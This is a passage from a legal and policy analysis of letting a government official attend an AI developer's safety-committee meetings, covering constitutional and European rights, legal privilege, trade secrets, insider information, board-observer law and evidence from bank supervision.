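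I expect this reply to succeed where a regulator attends a discussion of test results, but judges disagree about how far *Zauderer* extends beyond advertising. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the reports as commercial speech because they did not offer a transaction, and an internal risk assessment does not offer one either.

### Business privacy in Europe

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, the home and correspondence. The Convention binds the UK and every EU member state, and its court in Strasbourg gradually extended Article 8 to businesses. In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), officials searched a lawyer's office to find out who wrote an insulting letter about a judge. The court held that a person's home and private life can include professional premises, and that the search was disproportionate.

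Ten years later, in *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the court applied Article 8 to companies themselves. French officials had searched 56 construction firms on the same day and taken thousands of documents without a judge's approval. The ruling undermined part of *Hoechst*, in which the EU's Court of Justice had said that Article 8 did not cover business premises.

In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a warrant, and the company was fined for obstructing them. The court found a violation by four votes to three, because no judge had approved the inspection beforehand and no court had properly reviewed its necessity and scope afterwards. European law is therefore more flexible than *Patel*, since thorough review after an inspection can make up for the lack of a warrant. The Court of Justice relied on this in *Deutsche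 Bahn* (2015) when it held that the Commission did not need a warrant for its competition inspections.

Review after the fact works less well for meetings than for documents, because a court can order an agency to return papers and disregard their contents, but an official who attended a meeting cannot forget what was said. A European court might therefore require review before the meeting, although none appears to have said so.

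Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar right. The Charter applies to EU law and to member states when they carry it out. Under Article 52, any limit on the right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be proportionate to a genuine public interest. In practice, a court asks whether the measure helps to achieve its aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive.

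Preventing a serious cyberattack is clearly a legitimate aim, so the company would argue that less intrusive measures are enough. This argument would be strong if the regulator could read the committee's papers before the meeting and question the chair before the release. The regulator would have to explain what it expected to learn from listening to the meeting that it could not learn from the papers or the chair.

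### The right not to incriminate oneself

*Hale v. Henkel* established that American companies have no right to withhold evidence on the ground that it incriminates them. The chair of a safety committee can refuse to give answers that might lead to his or her own prosecution, but generally cannot use that right to withhold the company's minutes.

European companies have a limited right against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission had ordered a French chemicals company to answer questions about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but need not answer questions that would make it admit the breach. Under this rule, the Commission could ask an AI developer which test results its safety committee had seen, but not why the committee had agreed to break the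 law. Individuals have stronger protection. In 2021 the court held that a person under investigation for insider dealing could refuse to give answers that might expose him to a punitive fine.

A court would probably treat what directors say to each other in front of an official more like existing minutes than like a forced confession, because they are not answering the official's questions. If the official asked why the committee had ignored a legal duty, *Orkem* would apply.

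### One named meeting, on notice

Suppose a new statute lets the regulator attend the release meeting in the running example. The regulator must give five days' notice and explain why the meeting matters. Its official may hear only the discussion of the model's risks. The company can go to a judge before complying, and faces no penalty before the judge rules.

In the United States, this procedure would probably satisfy *Patel* whether or not AI is closely regulated. The property claim would be weak, because a single visit about a dangerous product closely resembles a safety inspection, and any compensation would be small. The speech and association claims would also be weak as long as the official heard only about model risk.

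European courts would probably accept the same procedure if the regulator could show why the papers and an interview were not enough. The critical test result would help, as would evidence that the company could not undo the release, for example because it planned to publish the model's weights. A regulator that wanted to attend only out of general interest would probably lose.

### A permanent seat

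An American court would be less sympathetic to a statute that gave an official a seat at every committee meeting with no end date, because a judge could not know in advance what each meeting would be about. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police eavesdrop for two months on a single court order. The Court compared the eavesdropping to a series of separate searches. An official who attends openly is less troubling than a hidden microphone, but the lack of an end date is a similar problem.

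The property claim would also be stronger, because the Court objected to a standing right of entry in *Cedar Point*. If the committee sometimes discussed politics or public advocacy, the company could also argue, citing *Americans for Prosperity Foundation*, that the seat was not narrowly tailored. Congress could make the seat more likely to survive these challenges by limiting it to agenda items on model risk and to developers above a fixed size, and by requiring the regulator to renew it each year.

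In Europe, a permanent seat would have a better chance. German and Austrian law has long required banks to admit officials to some of their meetings, which shows that European legislatures consider such access compatible with fundamental rights. A court might not agree in the case of AI. Banks are licensed and hold the public's deposits, and a developer could argue that the size of its models alone does not justify the same supervision. A European court would probably look for a clear threshold for imposing the seat, strict secrecy, and a way for the developer to challenge the seat once the risk had fallen.

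An American legislature that wanted a permanent seat for its regulator would do best to first create a licence for the most dangerous models. A licence would strengthen the argument that the industry is closely regulated, and it would be a benefit that the government could grant on condition that it has a right of entry.

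## What happens to privilege, confidentiality and directors' duties when an official attends?

If an official hears legal advice at a safety committee meeting, the company can lose privilege over that advice, even if the official never repeats it. The official may also learn trade secrets, or a launch date that would move a share price. If the release then goes wrong, the directors may point out that a regulator heard the whole discussion and did not object. A statute can deal with most of these problems. An agreement between the company and the regulator can deal with some, but probably can't prevent the loss of privilege in American courts.

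### How an official's presence can end privilege

Legal privilege lets a company refuse to disclose communications with its lawyers made for legal advice, provided they are kept confidential. If a lawyer advises the committee while an official is listening, an American court will usually find that the advice was never confidential. If the committee gives the official a copy of earlier written advice, the company waives (gives up) its privilege. Either way, someone who later sues the company over the model can probably obtain the advice too.

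Companies have argued for "selective waiver", under which a company that shows privileged advice to the government gives up its privilege only against the government. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted this theory in 1978. Every circuit to consider it since has rejected it, according to Mondaq's *In re Pacific Pictures Corp*.

*In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012) arose from a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer in a business venture with the heirs of the character's creators, gave privileged papers to federal prosecutors investigating a suspected crime against him. The Ninth Circuit held that he also had to give them to DC Comics, which was suing him. Privilege exists so that people will speak frankly to their lawyers, and the court did not think that selective waiver would make them any franker. A confidentiality letter from the prosecutors made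 no difference, because the parties had agreed to it long after the lawyers gave their advice. A regulator's promise to keep a committee's legal advice secret would probably fail to preserve privilege for the same reason.

A company that admits an official only because the law compels it has a better argument for keeping privilege, since an involuntary disclosure does not automatically waive it. But the company has to object. Toberoff had a grand jury subpoena, which would normally suggest compulsion. The Ninth Circuit still treated his disclosure as voluntary, because he had asked for the subpoena and did not withhold privileged papers when he could have.

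A developer that admits an official as a condition of its licence could find it harder to argue that it was compelled to disclose privileged material. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes how the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave privileged papers to a defence auditor and said that it had been obliged to. The First Circuit replied that MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor. By that reasoning, a developer might waive privilege by applying for a licence that required it to admit an official. A statute that imposed this condition would therefore also need a clause on privilege.

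### The clause in banking law

Banks faced this problem early because examiners read so many of their papers. Congress solved it with 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x), which lets a bank give information to its supervisor without losing privilege against anyone else. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that without this protection, banks would have to choose between making required disclosures and keeping privilege.

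The clause applies only to the agencies it lists. Congress did not add the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to the list when it created the bureau in 2010. The bureau claimed that the clause covered it anyway, as Mondaq's *CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information* describes, but banks had reason to worry until Congress added it in 2012. A new AI regulator would need its own clause from the start.

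Lawyers disagree about whether a bank must hand over privileged advice. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* argues that bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite. Section 1828(x) does not settle the matter because it deals only with what happens after a bank has handed over the information.

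An AI law could not simply copy the banking clause, which protects the "submission" of information. A plaintiff could argue that a committee submits nothing when an official overhears its lawyer. The new clause should expressly cover what an official hears. It should also be federal, because a state law might not bind a federal court hearing a federal claim.

### In-house lawyers in Europe

Under English law, by contrast, a company can show privileged advice to a regulator for a limited purpose and keep its privilege against everyone else. The High Court allowed the Royal Bank of Scotland to do this in 2015.

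Privilege covers fewer lawyers under EU law. In 2003, Commission officials inspecting the Manchester offices of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros copied two emails between a manager and Akzo's in-house competition lawyer, a member of the Dutch bar. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice held that the emails were not privileged, because an in-house lawyer depends on the company for a living and cannot be as independent as an outside lawyer. *AM&S* (1982) had already limited the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state.

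Both rulings concerned competition inspections, but a court would probably apply them to demands under the AI Act. The Commission could therefore demand the minutes of a general counsel's advice to the safety committee, even if the official had left the room before counsel gave it. Advice from an outside firm in San Francisco might not be privileged either. A developer that wants privilege in both the US and the EU should have an outside lawyer who is qualified in the EU advise on European law.

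### Splitting the meeting

The usual solution is to divide the meeting. The official hears the evidence about the model and leaves when the lawyer begins to advise on liability or a pending lawsuit. The lawyer's advice stays privileged, and the official misses nothing about the model as long as the committee uses the private part only for legal advice.

A company could abuse this, for example by having its general counsel present the most alarming test results, or by moving the argument about whether to delay into the private part of the meeting. In litigation over Google's search business in the 2020s, the US Justice Department accused the company of teaching employees to copy lawyers into sensitive emails so that it could later claim privilege. The judge declined to punish Google, though he criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

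Privilege protects a conversation with a lawyer but not the facts discussed in it, so a test result does not become privileged when a lawyer reads it aloud. If a conversation mixes legal and business advice, the Ninth Circuit asks which was its primary purpose, and whether to release a model is mainly a business and safety decision. But an official who has left the room cannot tell what was discussed. A sensible statute would require the committee to record the subject and length of each private session, forbid votes in those sessions, and let a judge or an independent lawyer read the notes if the regulator suspects abuse.

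### Trade secrets and public records

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide case discussed earlier under property rights, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it. Between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality for safety data that a manufacturer marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data later could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after 1978, when the law expressly allowed some disclosure.

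An AI statute's wording on confidentiality would therefore affect what the state owed if it later published a developer's secrets. The company would probably receive money rather than an order to keep the secrets confidential, and money would be a poor remedy if a rival had already read its training methods. Criminal law gives officials a stronger reason to be careful. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses such information without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. Bank examiners commit a similar offence under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* if they reveal who a bank's borrowers are.

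Journalists and competitors could also ask the regulator for its records. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information a company treats as private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Committee papers would normally qualify. State laws vary, and an exemption for reports filed by a company may not cover an official's notes.

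These exemptions do not stop a plaintiff from demanding an official's notes in a lawsuit. K&L Gates points out that banks can benefit from a separate bank examination privilege, which protects supervisors' opinions and discussions with a bank. An AI regulator could not assume that courts would extend it to AI supervision.

Some papers are too dangerous to copy. A report on a model that can find unknown flaws in power networks might describe those flaws, and a leak would hurt the networks' owners and customers more than the developer. The official can read such a report in a secure room at the company without taking it away. Attending the meeting does not require access to the model's weights.

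### Inside information

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* put the company's value at around $2 trillion that day. If news of a delayed model lowered the share price by 5 per cent, shareholders would lose about $100 billion. An official who learned of the delay at a committee meeting would have inside information, meaning facts that are not public and would affect the price.

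Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the same day that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident in its systems' safety. Investors therefore know that Anthropic may delay a model, but not which one or when. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars federal employees from using non-public information from their jobs for private profit. A regulator should also forbid the official to own shares in developers or their main investors, and keep a list of everyone who reads the notes. Insider trading is a risk even when the developer is unlisted, because a decision at OpenAI, for example, could move the share price of Microsoft, which owns a large stake in it.

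### The status of an observer

Company law contains few rules on board observers. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers* (2019) explains that their rights come almost entirely from the agreement that creates the seat. Zico Kolter's observer rights at OpenAI arise the same way. Most practitioners think that observers do not owe the company a director's duties of care and loyalty. However, a court may treat an observer who acts like a director as a "de facto director", despite the observer title.

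A federal appeals court considered the difference between directors and board observers in *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (2019). Tibet Pharmaceuticals had sold shares to the public without disclosing that its operating business had defaulted on a loan. Investors sued two observers, Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs, under a law that makes directors and people "performing similar functions" liable for such omissions. The company had warned in its offering document that the observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions.

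The Third Circuit ruled for the observers by two votes to one. They could not vote, their loyalty was to the bank that had chosen them, and the shareholders could not remove them. The majority held that even great influence is not the same as power. A regulator's official would also have no vote, would be loyal to the public, and could not be removed by shareholders. The ruling concerned only one section of securities law, but its reasoning suggests that an official who listens and asks questions would not become a director.

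An observer may also represent a competitor, as Microsoft's did at OpenAI. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI when OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, giving Microsoft almost no warning. After Altman returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer, who could attend board meetings and see confidential information. Microsoft sold AI products that competed with OpenAI's, so it could learn a rival's plans through the observer.

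Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while competition authorities in Brussels, London and Washington were examining the two companies' partnership. Microsoft said that it no longer needed an observer and that OpenAI's new board had made good progress. American law generally forbids the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies. In January 2025 the FTC and the Justice Department argued, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that a company should not be able to avoid this rule by calling its representative an observer.

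If one official attended the committees of several developers, that official would know when each planned to launch. A casual remark that a rival was waiting for more tests could affect a company's own decision about when to launch, and two companies that learned each other's plans this way could be accused of coordinating their releases. Assigning a different official to each company would reduce this risk, but each official would learn less without other companies to compare.

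### Who is responsible for the decision?

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic and OpenAI's main company, the board manages the business or directs the people who do. The board can let executives decide whether to release a model, as Anthropic's policy normally does, but directors cannot treat an official's attendance as a substitute for their own oversight.

The ice cream manufacturer Blue Bell made a similar argument after a 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people. When a shareholder sued the directors for failing to oversee food safety, the company pointed to its inspections by regulators. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because those inspections did not show that the board itself had any system for monitoring safety. A developer's directors should expect the same answer, and they may soon have more to monitor. The companies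 that signed the White House accord agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of their independent board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

A state other than Delaware would have to respect the internal-affairs doctrine, under which the law of a company's home state governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders. The doctrine spares companies from facing a different set of duties in each state. A developer could argue that who attends board meetings is a central internal affair. California could reply that it was protecting the public from a dangerous product, as a factory inspector does.

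California would have a much stronger argument for placing an observer on a board than a director of its own choosing, because an observer changes nobody's vote or duties. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, while the company's founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote. A state appointee would upset that balance. Congress could override the doctrine by statute, as it did when it required listed companies to have independent audit committees.

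In British law, section 251 of the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as someone whose directions or instructions the directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director can owe the company the same general duties as an ordinary director. The section makes exceptions for instructions, guidance or advice that a person gives in the exercise of a statutory function, and for advice from a minister acting in that role.

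Ofcom could rely on the statutory exception if its staff advised a board under the Online Safety Act. The AI Security Institute's staff might not be able to, because the institute has no statutory functions. The danger is small, because a few comments at a meeting do not make directors accustomed to obeying. But a court might take the claim more seriously if a British developer such as Google DeepMind routinely did whatever the institute's staff suggested.

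A company usually could not later treat an official's silence at a meeting as approval of a release. In 1990, the US Supreme Court refused benefits to a retired navy welder who had lost his entitlement by following wrong advice from government staff. If explicit advice did not bind the government in that case, silence is unlikely to. British and EU courts can hold a public body to its assurances, but normally only to clear ones.

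A regulator's silence can still matter over time. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to follow the Labor Department's new reading of overtime rules, partly because the department had left the industry's practice alone for decades. If an official had watched a developer apply a threshold loosely for two years, the developer could similarly claim unfair surprise at later enforcement, or at least ask for a lower penalty.

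The regulator itself faces little risk of liability for negligence in the United States. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), federal officials had gone far beyond observing a Texas savings bank. They recommended its new managers and advised on its daily business, and a shareholder claimed $100 million after it failed. The Supreme Court held that federal law protected the government from liability for such policy judgments. The regulator would find it harder to avoid political blame if its official had watched a disastrous decision being made.

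### The release meeting, minute by minute

Suppose the statute described earlier requires the committee in the running example to admit an official to one named meeting, but only for the discussion of the model's risks. The statute has no clause on privilege. The table shows one workable way to organise the morning.

| Time | The committee | The official |
|---|---|---|
| Two working days before | Sends the papers | Receives the agenda, test results, safeguards report and staff objections, but no legal advice |
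| 10:00 | Notes that the official has no vote and that silence is not approval | Confirms this for the minutes |
| 10:05 | Hears staff present the tests | Takes notes; reads the annex on software flaws without copying it |
| 10:50 | Questions staff about the safeguards | Asks factual questions but gives no advice |
| 11:20 | Takes advice from an outside lawyer on liability | Leaves |
| 11:40 | States the subject of the advice and repeats any new facts about the model | Returns and notes the explanation |
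| 11:45 | Debates the release and votes | Notes the decision, its conditions and any dissent |
| 12:10 | Turns to pricing and lobbying | Leaves |

The hardest choice is whether the official should stay when members discuss the launch date. If they discuss it only after the vote, the official has no reason to stay. But if someone argues before the vote that waiting for another test would let a rival take the market, the official should hear it, because the argument is part of how the committee weighs the risk. The chair should not be able to make the official leave by calling it a commercial matter.

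The official takes notes by hand and makes no recording, because a recording would be easier to leak and more useful to a plaintiff. The notes cover what people said about the risk but leave out technical details that would help an attacker. The company can mark trade secrets in a copy of the notes within two days, but it cannot delete anything. The official may point out an error in the draft minutes but should not sign them, since approving minutes is a member's job.

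After the meeting, the official can share the notes with named colleagues who work on the case and with the regulator's lawyers. Banking law has rules for sharing information outside the regulator. Under the U.S. Code's *Cooperation with foreign supervisors*, American bank supervisors must obtain any necessary agreement to keep the information confidential before sharing it with foreign authorities. The U.S. Code also requires antitrust agencies to keep confidential the data that bank supervisors share with them for a merger review.

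An AI statute should also cover informal requests from inside the government. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that the White House had recently asked staff at the federal testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. A developer might reasonably worry that a committee's discussion would reach people who also negotiate contracts with its rivals. If officials had to make every transfer of their notes in writing and state its purpose, the company could at least find out later where the notes had gone. The official would still need a quick way to warn the owner of a vulnerable power network.

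The company will also want a promise that the regulator will not use the notes to punish it. Parliament or Congress could reasonably forbid their use in unrelated matters, such as tax. A complete ban would be a mistake, because a committee could then make evidence of lawbreaking unusable by admitting the offence to the official.

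## Does access to boards and committees improve supervision?

Nobody appears to have measured what happens when a frontier developer lets a regulator attend its safety committee. Even in banking there is little research on attendance itself, so most of the evidence concerns close supervision in general. Banks that get more of their supervisors' time seem to take fewer bad risks. But some well-known failures happened at banks where officials had excellent access, and in several cases the officials knew about the problem and did too little.

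### What extra attention does to a bank

Simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would be misleading, because supervisors spend the most time on banks that are already in trouble. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, avoided this problem by using differences between Federal Reserve districts. The Federal Reserve supervises banking groups through twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose districts have had the same boundaries since 1913. Each Reserve Bank concentrates on the largest groups in its own district. In December 2014 the largest group in the St Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A mid-sized bank can therefore get much more attention in one district than in another, for reasons unrelated to its risk.

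Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 confirmed the pattern. The top banks in each district, roughly the largest five, received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, performance and ratings would predict. Hirtle and her colleagues matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The closely supervised banks had a 15 to 25 per cent lower share of bad loans, and the difference in risk grew during downturns. A 20 per cent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 per cent fall in the volatility of earnings. The closely supervised banks did not grow more slowly or earn less.

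This is good evidence that supervision has an effect, although the method cannot rule out other differences between the matched banks, such as how much competition they face. The comparison excludes the very largest banks because they had no equivalents in other districts, and frontier developers may resemble those banks most. The hours also cover everything from reading reports to meeting managers, so they cannot be used to compare the value of an hour in a boardroom with that of an hour reviewing loan files.

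Hirtle and colleagues suggest that supervision may work by giving a bank's own risk managers more influence over colleagues who want to expand. If so, a regulator who says little at a developer's meetings could still help its safety staff, because executives who overruled them would expect to have to explain why to the regulator later.

Other research also links supervision to lower bank risk. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, describes a study in which bank risk fell after public enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a practice. Studies of supervisory office closures found that banks took more risk and became less profitable after their supervisors moved further away.

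### Watching a board at work

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has probably studied board behaviour more than any other supervisor has. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011, after the financial crisis, and employed organisational psychologists as well as financial specialists. Between May 2011 and December 2012, DNB carried out roughly 30 surveys at banks, insurers and pension funds, concentrating on directors and other senior people. Its staff interviewed people and often observed a board meeting late in an investigation to check their existing impression. They looked, for example, at whether the chief executive dominated the discussion.

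Conley, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?*, interviewed DNB staff, bankers and their advisers about the programme. They heard of a chief executive whom DNB persuaded to leave and who later thanked it. At another institution, a director was furious about DNB's report, but two years later the institution had made the proposed changes. A third institution changed little and stayed resentful. The researchers did not set out to measure the programme's effectiveness, and concluded that its tangible effect was unproven. Several bankers declined to be interviewed, so the sample may have missed those who were most hostile or whom DNB had criticised most.

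DNB's own researchers reported in a later follow-up that much had improved but a lot of work remained. According to the law firm Allen & Overy, the European Central Bank observes meetings less often, partly to see which topics directors neglect, and does not want to take part regularly.

### Directors chosen by the government

There is better data on a stronger form of access, the power to appoint directors. During the financial crisis, the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks. If a bank missed six quarterly payments on that investment, the Treasury could appoint up to two voting directors. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) examines how the banks responded.

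Bank managers wanted to avoid these directors. Among banks that had missed one to three payments, the number of missed payments rose by an average of about 0.8 in the next quarter. The average increase was 0.42 for banks that had missed five, but 0.77 for those that had missed six, when making another payment could no longer stop the Treasury from appointing directors. No other penalty took effect at the sixth missed payment, so the prospect of new directors probably explains the smaller increase at five.

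Of the 162 banks that became eligible, only 16 received a Treasury director. Compared with similar banks in the programme, those 16 became more profitable, reduced their share of bad loans and paid their chief executives less. Mücke and colleagues found no difference in the trends before the appointments. But 16 banks is a small group, and the Treasury chose them mainly by size. In a later summary, Pezone (2023), a co-author, says the team cannot definitively claim that the directors caused the improvement.

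The threat of appointed directors may itself have encouraged banks to maintain their capital. When the Treasury announced in 2013 that it would stop appointing directors, banks that had missed fewer than six payments let their capital ratios fall. A developer might improve its safety process to avoid an official's attendance, if the law made attendance depend on the company's conduct. Giving officials a permanent seat at every large developer would not create this incentive.

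The Treasury's directors were not supervisors. The Treasury found them through search firms, the banks paid them, and they had to act in the interests of their bank and all its shareholders. The Treasury also had an investor's interest in getting its money back, which a safety regulator would not share.

The same programme included non-voting observers, who were closer to the official in the running example. After a fifth missed payment, the U.S. Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings, but the bank could refuse. HousingWire's *Obama administration steps up monitoring of banks that miss TARP payments* reported that the Treasury was monitoring meetings at nearly 20 banks. The Treasury said it would use the observers' reports when deciding where to appoint directors.

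Voluntary access can fail at the companies that most need supervision. Several banks refused to admit the observers. One was Saigon National Bank in California, which had missed all 17 of its payments, more than any other bank past the threshold, according to Banking Exchange.

### Failing to see and failing to act

Beim (2014), a finance professor and former banker, told the Senate that the president of the New York Fed, William Dudley, had asked him in 2009 to study systemic risk. His report, written with a colleague at the New York Fed, also examined why its supervisors, who worked closely with the country's largest banks, had not been more effective before the financial crisis. Beim concluded that they had deferred to the banks too much and followed up problems too weakly. Staff were reluctant to disagree with their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. One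 interviewee described seeing "capture", in which officials come to share the outlook of the firms they supervise, set in within three weeks.

JPMorgan Chase later hid a problem from the OCC examiners stationed at the bank. In 2012 it lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades by an office in London. Senate investigators found that the bank had left the London office's results out of some of its regular reports to the OCC. Better access might have let the examiners see those results. But the investigators also criticised the OCC for not following up on breaches of risk limits that did appear in the reports.

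Supervisors had found many problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. Its assets had tripled in two years to more than $211 billion, and much of the money was in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published seven weeks after the failure, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. In May 2022 supervisors had told the bank that its board's oversight was ineffective. They had been preparing an enforcement action for more than seven months when the bank collapsed.

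According to the review, supervisors also failed to fully understand how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. In April 2022 the bank changed an assumption in its model of interest-rate risk, which made the risk look smaller without changing the bonds it held. An official who attended the relevant committee might have heard someone question the change. A developer's safety committee could similarly reinterpret a threshold after an unwelcome test result, and the regulator might not notice unless it knew how the committee had applied the threshold before.

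But hearing about the change sooner would have helped only if someone had then made the bank respond, which the Federal Reserve had the legal power to do. According to the review, the delay was partly due to a policy change that had led supervisors to gather more evidence before acting.

Outside testers of AI models face the same difficulty. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Bogen, of the advocacy group the Center for Democracy & Technology, told an interviewer that these testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The official in the running example might hear a safety committee approve a model that the company's own staff think is too dangerous. If the regulator needs seven months to decide what to do, attending the meeting will mostly help it understand afterwards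 what went wrong.

### Will directors speak less freely?

The Dutch bankers disagreed about whether observers changed how a board behaved. One said that his board had agreed to be on its best behaviour but stopped noticing the observers after five minutes. Another said the supervisors believed that a truly domineering chief executive could hide it for only half an hour. A third, a chief executive, told his colleagues during an observed meeting that they were acting weird.

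The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee (the FOMC) provides a more systematic test. In 1993 its members learned that verbatim records of their meetings existed and would become public after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to analyse transcripts from before and after this discovery. They compared newer members, who had more reason to worry about their reputations, with veterans. The newer members came better prepared and used more data, but they also conformed more and debated less. The economists thought the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

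Members of a safety committee should be less cautious in front of one official who must keep the discussion confidential than they would be in public, but that official's agency might sue the company. Conley and his colleagues found that many bankers believed DNB's observations would affect its separate assessments of whether they were fit to be directors. DNB denied any direct link. A lawyer who advised boards thought the bankers' belief was the main reason the programme had changed anything.

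Removing every consequence to put directors at ease would therefore be a mistake, but a regulator could promise not to penalise anyone merely for raising a doubt or disagreeing with a colleague. One bank's chief executive told the interviewers that his directors hid their disagreements because DNB might take them as a sign of dysfunction, although DNB staff said they regarded open debate as healthy. The regulator may have to show over several meetings that it welcomes debate before people believe it.

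### Will the real decision move elsewhere?

That chief executive's board settled its disagreements before DNB arrived. A consultant said that some of his clients postponed sensitive topics until the observers had gone. Nobody knows how common this is, but a company can arrange it with a few phone calls the evening before.

Legal wording as broad as India's helps a little, but it does not cover a conversation in a car. Having other sources is a better protection. Conley and his colleagues suggested more observation, checked against interviews with people lower in the organisation. At a frontier developer, these people would include the engineers who ran the tests and the staff who wrote the safeguards report. The official could ask them what they had recommended, whether anyone had asked them to change it, and when they first heard that the release would go ahead.

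Routine business records can help too. If the company had promised a launch date to customers or booked the computing power to serve them before the committee met, the official would have good reason to ask what was left to decide. The answer may be innocent, because companies often prepare for a release they are still willing to cancel.

Meeting papers make it harder to stage a debate, because the author of a critical test report can see that the committee never discussed it. The official should read the drafts as well as the final version, at least when a serious warning was cut from the drafts. Reading both takes much longer than attending the meeting.

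### Will the official become too sympathetic?

Officials who spend years with the same company may come to see its problems as its executives do. They may also hope to work for it later. This is a particular concern in AI because developers pay far more than governments, and both hire from the same small group of specialists.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014), a study of American banks, suggests that the results of supervision can depend on who does it. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, and federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. This does not prove that the banks had captured the state examiners, who may have had fewer resources or worried more about the local economy. But a single observer's opinion of a developer is not a neutral measurement.

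Rotation is the usual remedy. The OCC moves the lead examiners of large banks after about five years. Federal law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year after leaving the agency before they can take a job at a bank they supervised. An AI regulator could also ask a colleague who has never met the committee to review the official's conclusions. Beim recommended hiring people who think independently, even if some turn out to be disruptive.

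Rotation loses knowledge, because each new official has to learn the company from the beginning. When Silicon Valley Bank grew too large for one group of supervisors in 2021 and moved to another, the new team took more than a year to issue its first ratings. Appointing two officials with staggered terms would avoid some of this loss, but most AI authorities would struggle to find even one suitable person for each developer.

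Rotation also cannot fix a regulator whose managers dislike confrontation. In 2012, three years after Beim's report, the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner who had spent seven months supervising Goldman Sachs. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's handling of conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

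### Will the public feel safer than it is?

If people hear that a regulator attended a meeting about a model, they may assume that it approved the model. The company might encourage that impression in its advertising, and its own staff might become less careful. One adviser told Conley and his colleagues that bankers had started looking to DNB to tell them what to do, instead of thinking critically about their own culture.

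When supervisory findings are secret, people are more likely to assume that a supervised company is safe. The findings against Silicon Valley Bank were confidential, so its customers knew that the Federal Reserve supervised it but not that the bank had so many unresolved problems. A regulator cannot publish a safety committee's discussion, but it could report each year how many meetings it attended, how often it raised a concern and how many of those concerns the companies had resolved. It could also forbid developers from mentioning its attendance when they promote a model.

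The argument has limits, because the public may also assume that someone in government is checking the most dangerous models when nobody is, and keeping the regulator out would not correct that mistake.

### Can today's AI authorities use a seat?

Sending an official to a monthly meeting costs little, but the regulator also has to pay for the staff needed to understand what is discussed. If it assigned five people to each of five developers to read papers, interview staff and follow up, at $250,000 per person, it would spend $6.25 million a year. These are rough assumptions, and a team of five is small compared with the OCC's roughly 65 people at JPMorgan.

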